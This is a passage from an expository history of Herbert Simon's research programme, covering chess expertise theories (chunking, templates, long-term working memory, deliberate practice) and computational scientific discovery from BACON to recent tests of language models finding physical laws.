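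A puzzle that Newell and Simon used illustrates how researchers turned protocols into programs. Each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. A solver may begin by saying that 5 plus 5 is 10, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. In the next column, two Ls plus the carried 1 give R, so R is odd. In the leftmost column, 5 plus G, plus any carry, gives R, so R is more than 5 and must be 7 or 9.

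The researchers split the transcript into short statements, worked out what the solver knew at each point, and wrote a production rule for each kind of step, such as "if a column has a new value in it, work out what follows for the other letters". They ran the rules as a program and compared its steps with the solver's. Where the two differed, a rule was missing or wrong. Klahr and Kotovsky count this use of protocols to check programs among Simon's main contributions to psychology. Rules written to fit one transcript may only restate it, so a good test needs a new problem or a second person.

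Newell and Simon took the methods of the General Problem Solver partly from protocols, which recorded students thinking aloud as they solved problems. The production rules they used to model such protocols became a standard way to build expert systems. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom later built Soar, a general problem-solving program with a learning method they called chunking. After Soar solves a subproblem by search, it stores the result as a new rule so that it can recognise the situation next time and skip the search.

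### Gobet's templates

Fernand Gobet, a Swiss psychologist and international chess master, joined Simon at Carnegie Mellon when experimental results had cast doubt on the chunking theory. If chunks are held in short-term memory, another task should displace them. Neil Charness had tested this in 1976 with a 30-second delay, and recall of the chess position fell by only 6 to 8%. Masters could also remember four or five boards viewed one after another. In *Expert Memory* (1998), Gobet reviews these results and explains them with templates.

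A template is a large chunk with slots for details that vary between positions. Suppose a player has often met the same arrangement of ten pieces, with a bishop on any of three nearby squares. The template holds the ten pieces as a fixed core and the bishop's square as a slot. When the player sees the position again, they recognise the core and fill in the slot in under a second. Without the slot, the player would need a separate chunk for each square, and each new chunk would take eight seconds to learn. Slots can also hold a plan or a likely move, which is how Gobet connects the pattern on the board with an understanding of the game.

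Gobet built the theory into a program called CHREST, short for Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures. It sorts positions through a net like EPAM's. When several branches below a chunk test the same square or the same type of piece, CHREST turns that feature into a slot. The idea of retrieval structures came from Ericsson's work with Chase, and Gobet had already borrowed it in *A computer model of chess memory* (1993).

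CHREST also explained why stronger players keep a small advantage even on random boards, a result that contradicted the textbooks. Gobet and Simon (1996) reported the result in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*. They collected 13 experiments with short viewing times and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12. If skill made no difference, the chance of 12 or more such results would be (13 + 1)/2¹³, or about 0.0017. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, which had only one master. The advantage was about one piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with five pieces on real boards.

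Gobet and Simon's explanation is that someone who knows more patterns is more likely to find one by chance in a random position. In their simulations, recall of random boards rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks the program had learned. They also checked whether masters were guessing more, and found that masters put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters later tested 36 players on positions randomised in several ways, and again found that skill affected recall.

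CHREST has been used mainly in psychology. Gobet and Peter Jansen built a chess program, CHUMP, that used learned patterns to propose moves, but it had no visible influence on the engines that came to dominate the game.

### Templates or long-term working memory

Ericsson had a different solution to the same problems. In 1995 he and the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed that experts learn to use part of long-term memory as if it were short-term memory. They called this long-term working memory. Experts attach new information to a retrieval structure, as Faloon did, or to what they already know, and a brief interruption does not erase it. Ericsson and Kintsch applied the idea to waiters remembering orders, to doctors, and to ordinary readers, who can resume a text after a break.

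Gobet objected that the theory fails in chess, the field with the best data. Ericsson and Kintsch had suggested that masters use a retrieval structure like a mental board of 64 squares. A master would have to store a piece every 160 milliseconds to place 32 pieces on it in five seconds, whereas Faloon took a second for each digit. A master with such a structure should also recall random positions well, but masters get only about 5.5 pieces right. The theory survives if the structure stores whole patterns instead of single pieces, but then it explains masters' recall mainly by pattern recognition, as Gobet's own theory does.

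Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, added that general-purpose retrieval structures are characteristic of people who deliberately train their memory, as Faloon did. Chess players, by contrast, remember positions as a by-product of playing. Ericsson and Kintsch (2000), in *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots*, in turn criticized Gobet's slots and did not accept them as a version of their own theory. Gobet replied that they had overlooked his definitions, which allow a slot to hold either a single item or a whole chunk.

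Gobet has the better case on chess, because CHREST gives times and quantities that an experiment could contradict. Delaney (2018) finds gaps in both theories and also asks for models of long-term working memory that make adequate predictions. Ericsson deserves the credit on memory for digits, and Simon's side accepted this. Richman, Staszewski and Simon (1995) substantially revised Chase and Simon's account of expert memory when they simulated a digit expert with a new version of EPAM.

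### Is practice enough?

Simon and Chase had said that mastery takes ten years. Ericsson investigated what people did in those years. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violinists at a music academy in Berlin to estimate how much they had practised alone at each age. By 18, the best group had averaged about 7,400 hours, the good group 5,300 and the future music teachers 3,400.

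Ericsson and his colleagues used the term deliberate practice for training designed to improve performance, with effort and feedback, which excludes playing for pleasure. They argued that the amount of such practice largely explains who becomes an expert, and that innate talent matters little apart from traits such as height. Their study of violinists cannot prove this. More gifted children may practise more because they improve faster, and the practice figures rely on the violinists' memories going back to early childhood.

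Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli tested the theory in 2007 with 104 Argentine chess players. Those who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average, but one had needed about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. Some players had practised for over 20,000 hours without becoming masters. In 2014 David Hambrick and colleagues, including Gobet and Campitelli, reanalysed earlier studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for about 34% of the variance in chess skill and 30% in music. The chess figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58, which is strong but leaves most of the differences between players unexplained.

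Ericsson replied that his critics had counted the wrong kind of practice. Gobet and Campitelli's totals included practice with other people, including games, while he meant focused work on particular weaknesses. He also distrusted estimates of practice that people made years later, and said that nobody had identified the talents that were supposed to explain the remaining differences in performance. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed a large set of studies, counting only practice that came closer to his definition. Their estimate of the variance in performance explained by practice rose to 29%, or 61% after correcting for measurement error.

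The higher figure depends on this large correction. The stricter definition also risks making the theory hard to refute, because researchers could count only the practice that works. Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study in 2019 and found that the best and the good violinists had each practised for about 11,000 hours by the age of 20, while the weakest group had practised for about 6,000. Long practice looks necessary for expertise, but the amount of practice varied too widely among Gobet's masters for practice alone to determine who becomes an expert. The dispute took place within psychology and changed how researchers and coaches think about training, but it had little direct effect on AI.

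### Recognition or look-ahead

If masters depend on patterns, they should still play well when they have little time to calculate. Gobet and Simon looked for evidence in the games that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against four to eight strong opponents at once. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), they reported that his strength fell only slightly. With four later matches added, his median performance was 2682 Elo points, while his tournament rating was mostly between 2700 and 2800. They concluded that recognition contributes more than look-ahead.

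In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst argued that calculation matters more in chess than Gobet and Simon had allowed, because grandmasters blunder more when they have less time. They used a computer to find blunders by grandmasters who had played each other in both slow games, at about three minutes a move, and rapid games, at under thirty seconds a move. The players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. In an unpublished reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet pointed out that the players made only 36% more blunders in rapid games, even though they had less than a sixth of the time. He argued that the increase should have been greater if calculation were the key.

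In Ken Thompson's experiments with the chess machine Belle around 1980, searching one half-move deeper took roughly six times as long and added about 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. A program that only searched would therefore also lose only a modest amount of strength if given a sixth of the time, so Kasparov's results and the blunder counts cannot show whether recognition or search is the better explanation. Gobet's stronger point is that recognition takes place throughout the search, since each imagined position brings new patterns to mind. In SEARCH, his model of this process, a simulated grandmaster with 150,000 chunks gets 62% of its candidate moves from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from rules of thumb.

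Machines can now play chess at a high level without explicit look-ahead. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network on ten million games to judge the moves available in a position. Without trying out continuations, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. But it learned from move evaluations computed by Stockfish, a program that searches deeply, so much of its skill derived from search done in advance.

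The network may also calculate internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined another chess network, from the Leela Chess Zero project. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity 92% of the time. Recognition and look-ahead are thus hard to separate even in a machine whose internal workings researchers can inspect in full. These networks did not come from CHREST or from Chase and Simon's study. They show that stored knowledge can replace much of the search during play, as Simon thought it did in masters, but they learned from far more games than any person could play.

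## Kenneth Kotovsky, Pat Langley and discovery as search

Kenneth Kotovsky and Pat Langley worked with Simon on how to find a pattern that nobody has pointed out, a step that comes before recognising learned patterns as a chess master does. Simon thought such discovery was ordinary problem solving, a heuristic search through possible patterns. If he was right, a program that solves intelligence-test puzzles should need only modest changes to find a law of physics.

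### Letter series and monsters

In 1963 Simon and Kotovsky published a program that completes letter series, a common item in intelligence tests in which the solver has to continue a row such as M A B M B C M C D M. The program used the alphabet and a few relations between letters, chiefly "same" and "next" (the following letter of the alphabet).

It first looks for the period, the interval at which the pattern repeats. Here M appears in every third place, so the period is three, and the row divides into groups of three.

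| Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|
| M | A | B |
| M | B | C |
| M | C | D |
| M | ? | ? |

The program then looks for a relation that accounts for the letter in each place. Place 1 is always the same letter. Place 2 is the next letter after the one above it, and place 3 is the next letter after the one on its left. The series therefore continues with D and E. The solver only has to remember the rule and the current letter in place 2.

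The series R S C D S T D E T U E F uses the same two relations with a period of four, and continues with U V F G. But the solver must keep two places in the alphabet in mind, one for the run R, S, T and one for C, D, E. Simon and Kotovsky found that people generally had more trouble with series of this kind, so the theory explained which puzzles are hard as well as how to solve them.

Kotovsky returned to the question of what makes problems difficult in 1985, with Simon and the psychologist John Hayes. They used disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. In one version, three monsters pass globes of different sizes to each other, and in another they keep their globes but shrink or enlarge them. The problem spaces match state for state, and with three discs or globes each has only 27 states. Yet the hardest versions took people about 16 times as long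 as the easiest. The slow solvers had trouble keeping the rules in mind while planning, and they finished quickly once they could plan two moves together. Practising the rules beforehand helped.

The size of a problem space is therefore a poor guide to how hard the problem is for people. The way someone describes the problem also matters, and this became the main difficulty in judging Langley's programs.

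### BACON and Kepler's third law

Langley wrote BACON, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, to find laws in measurements. Darden (1997), in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*, describes it as an extension of Simon and Kotovsky's work on sequences. An early version, which Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, presented, was a set of production rules. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the three that do most of the work:

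- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.
- If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose that it is always constant.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The table gives both as multiples of Earth's values.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
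|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so BACON calculates D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which barely changes. BACON proposes that D³/P² is constant and stops. It never calculates most of the formulas it could have built from D and P.

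The program gets this far because it treats a ratio it has defined like any measurement. A statistician could find the relation in one step by plotting the logarithm of P against the logarithm of D, which gives a straight line with a slope of 1.5. Langley and Zytkow answer that past scientists did not use such methods, and that rules of thumb can cover a wider range of laws.

Many laws involve more than two quantities. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, show how a later version, BACON.6, finds the gas law by changing one quantity at a time. With one unit of gas at 10°C, pressures of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 go with volumes of 2.36, 1.18 and 0.78, so pressure times volume stays near 2,350. At 20°C the product is about 2,440, and at 30°C about 2,520. It follows the line 8.32T + 2,271.4, where T is the temperature. Doubling the amount of gas, N, doubles both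 numbers in that formula. The law is therefore

PV = N(8.32T + 2,271.4) = 8.32N(T + 273)

The 273 converts Celsius to absolute temperature. Nobody had given the program that number, but the user had told it which forms of equation to try.

BACON could also invent properties. In about 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black worked out why mercury changes the temperature of a mixture so much less than water does. An equation can't use the names "water" and "mercury", so BACON gives each substance a number: 1 for water, 0.456 for alcohol and 0.0332 for mercury. These are their specific heats. Mixing a kilogram of water at 20°C with a kilogram of mercury at 80°C, for example, gives a final temperature of (1 × 20 + 0.0332 × 80) / 1.0332, or 21.9°C. At first the numbers only restate the measurements, but when BACON reuses them for other mixtures, such as mercury with alcohol, the resulting predictions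 could be wrong. Darden considers this the most creative of BACON's abilities.

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave the planetary problem to 14 volunteers and recorded them thinking aloud. The volunteers saw the distances and periods as plain numbers and weren't told what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Their searches used rules of thumb similar to BACON's. The last step of a famous discovery is therefore within reach of an ordinary able person if someone else has already chosen the right two sets of numbers to compare.

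### What the program was given

The case against BACON centres on that proviso. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that the first version found Kepler's law from three imaginary planets. Their distances were 1, 4 and 9 and their periods 1, 8 and 27, which its designers had chosen to fit the law exactly. A quadratic formula fits them just as well, and Heeffer suspects that BACON missed it because its rules favoured Kepler's answer. This particular argument is weak, because a quadratic has three adjustable constants and can pass through any three such points, whereas Kepler's law has one. A fourth planet at distance 16 would have distinguished the two formulas, since Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69.

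The law of refraction is a better case. When light passes from air into water, the sine of its angle in the air divided by the sine of its angle in the water is constant. BACON.4 found this after its designers told it to look at sines, and knowing to look at sines was most of the discovery. The designers gave a later version the lengths of the sides of triangles instead, but the ratios of those lengths are the sines.

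Heeffer also looked at the measurements astronomers had, a table from Ptolemy's *Optics* of the second century. For light entering water at 10°, 20° and 30°, it lists angles of 8°, 15.5° and 22.5° in the water, and each further step is half a degree smaller than the one before. If n is the angle in air in tens of degrees, the whole table fits the formula (33n − n²)/4 exactly. Real refraction does not follow this formula; at 80° the table has 50°, while the sine law gives about 48°. Ancient astronomers commonly built tables with evenly shrinking steps, and someone had evidently adjusted the measurements to match. A program given this table could have found a formula that fit the data perfectly but was wrong. Kepler, who used a medieval copy, saw that its author had tampered with the figures.

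Kepler did not find his third law the way BACON does, either. He had the necessary data for seventeen years, during which he tried to match the planets to musical intervals and regular solids. He thought of the right relation on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a mistake in calculation, and came back to it on 15 May. Heeffer concludes, plausibly, that Kepler was testing mathematical ideas against the data, but admits that Kepler never explained where the idea for the law came from. The record does count against the claim in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) that the law was "a product of pure Baconian induction".

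Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, objects to treating discovery as the work of one mind. His example is KEKADA, a program by Deepak Kulkarni and Simon that retraced how the biochemist Hans Krebs found the chemical cycle by which the body makes urea. Krebs's assistant, Kurt Henseleit, did much of the laboratory work and kept the notes, but the program models a single scientist. Kulkarni and Simon also treated laboratory notebooks as reports of thinking. The notebooks fall short of the standard Simon had set with Ericsson for such reports, because scientists write them to record results, often long after the thinking took place.

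### How Simon and Langley replied

Langley and colleagues replied mainly that critics had mistaken their aim, which was to find methods sufficient for making such discoveries, not to explain historical details. Langley and Zytkow conceded that Black, Ohm and Coulomb had worked differently from the programs. One working method is enough to refute philosophers such as Karl Popper, who held that there could be no logic of discovery, so the reply is a good answer to them. But it is a poor defence of the group's 1987 book, *Scientific Discovery*, in which they said their concern was to describe and explain how discoveries happen.

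In response to the charge that they had built the answer into the program, Bradshaw and colleagues said that they had tested early versions mainly on Kepler's law, Ohm's law and the law of refraction, without Black's law in mind. The program's success on Black's law is evidence that it is general, but the evidence is limited because they already knew the law and still chose what the program would measure.

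Langley and Zytkow also appealed to satisficing, arguing that a discovery method need not guarantee the best law if it finds good ones with reasonable effort. BACON satisfices, so it may miss a better law.

The group accepted that BACON covered only a small part of science and wrote other programs for other parts. *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024) sets out a research agenda for filling the gaps. It lists eight abilities that a complete system would need and gives examples of programs that have some of them.

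| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Sort things into categories | A program that grouped stars by their infrared spectra |
| Find laws without numbers | GLAUBER, which found that acids react with alkalis to form salts |
| Find numerical laws | BACON |
| Work out hidden structure | DENDRAL |
| Infer causes | TETRAD, for data from the social sciences |
| Explain change through processes | MECHEM, which proposed chemical reaction pathways |
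| Choose experiments and observations | Adam, a robot that tested hypotheses about yeast genes |
| Measure things and identify variables | SKICAT, which told stars from galaxies in sky surveys |

Few systems combine even two or three of these abilities. Combining them is difficult partly because each program expects input that people have prepared, such as a ready-made list of chemicals, and partly because scientists revise their categories, which can upset every law that depends on them. Langley proposes running the abilities in roughly the order they appeared in the history of science, from categories to laws to explanations, and recording what depends on what. He suggests trying this in a simulated chemistry laboratory, where researchers would know the right answers.

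### Law discovery in 2026

Later researchers replaced BACON's three rules with stronger methods. Some programs repeatedly vary equations and keep the ones that fit best, while others fit an equation with many possible terms and discard those that contribute little. The newest approach is to give the problem to a language model that can run its own calculations.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested fourteen models on 118 problems from current research. In one part, the models looked for formulas that fit real data better than published ones. On a scale where the best published formula scores 50, OpenAI's GPT-6 averaged 51. A formula could fit the data well and still be scientifically wrong. One model's best formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance that does not exist.

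In the other part, the researchers altered a published law, for example by adding a term, and hid it in a simulator. The models started with no data and had to choose what to measure. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of cases, and in 39% of the cases where no model could recite the published version from memory. Although people had still chosen the variables, this went well beyond BACON, which tried every combination of the values its user supplied.

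The models were better at producing laws than at choosing among them. Huang and colleagues used data the models had not seen to score the formulas each had tried. The best formula that GPT-5.4-mini tried beat the one it submitted by 14 points on average. For GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. Some gap is inevitable because the researchers used the unseen data to pick the best formula. In a separate test, however, GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own answers, and in 60% of cases it passed over one that was better on fit or scientific validity and no worse on the other. BACON, by contrast, had a simple, firm test for laws but could generate few kinds of them.

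Organising the search can help a language model discover laws. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) had an ordinary program choose the measurements while a language model proposed the laws. The program began much as BACON did, by changing one input at a time, and used logarithms to look for powers. With GPT-4.1, an older model, this method cut the average number of measurements from 43 to 9 and the average error by about three quarters. The share of laws recovered rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%, and measurements chosen at random worked about as well as those chosen to separate rival formulas. Part of the drop in measurements also came from the smaller batches that the program allowed.

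Much larger searches have produced new mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which had a language model write short programs, scored each one automatically and gave the best back to the model to improve. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points of a grid as possible with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, where the largest known set had 496. A computer can verify this result conclusively, which it can't do for a scientific law fitted to measurements. The result supports the view that search can make discoveries, but it is not evidence that the method came from Simon.

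### Langley and machine learning

Langley also helped to shape machine learning as a field. He was the founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986, according to the biography with his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. His early editorials covered human learning, scientific discovery, grammar and concept formation. In 1988, Langley and Zytkow described the field as the search for ways to acquire the large amounts of specialist knowledge on which intelligence relies. This followed Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, but programs would learn the knowledge instead of people collecting it by interviewing experts. Discovery by programs like BACON was one branch of this work.

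In a 2011 essay for the same journal, "The changing science of machine learning", Langley complained that the field had narrowed. Researchers had once studied how a system learns to reason, solve problems and use language. Now, he argued, most worked on classification and prediction, and compared programs by their scores on shared datasets. These comparisons were partly the result of his own earlier calls for more experiments. In 2012 he founded another journal, *Advances in Cognitive Systems*.

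His complaint was fair about 2011 but fits the present less well. Language models reason, solve problems and use language, and they learned to do so largely through the statistical methods whose dominance he regretted. In 2024 Langley still objected to judging systems by predictive accuracy alone. Responding to the excitement over "generative AI", he also remarked that discovery programs had always generated candidates from a starting point and a set of permitted steps. By August 2026 he and several colleagues accepted that language models could help survey the literature, gather knowledge and support reasoning, though they expected AI to work with scientists more than to replace them.

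Langley has held most firmly to the condition that a discovery must appear in a notation scientists already use, such as an equation or a reaction pathway. The models Huang and colleagues tested meet this condition, because each had to submit a formula that a physicist can read. How the models select one formula over another is harder to inspect than BACON's three rules.
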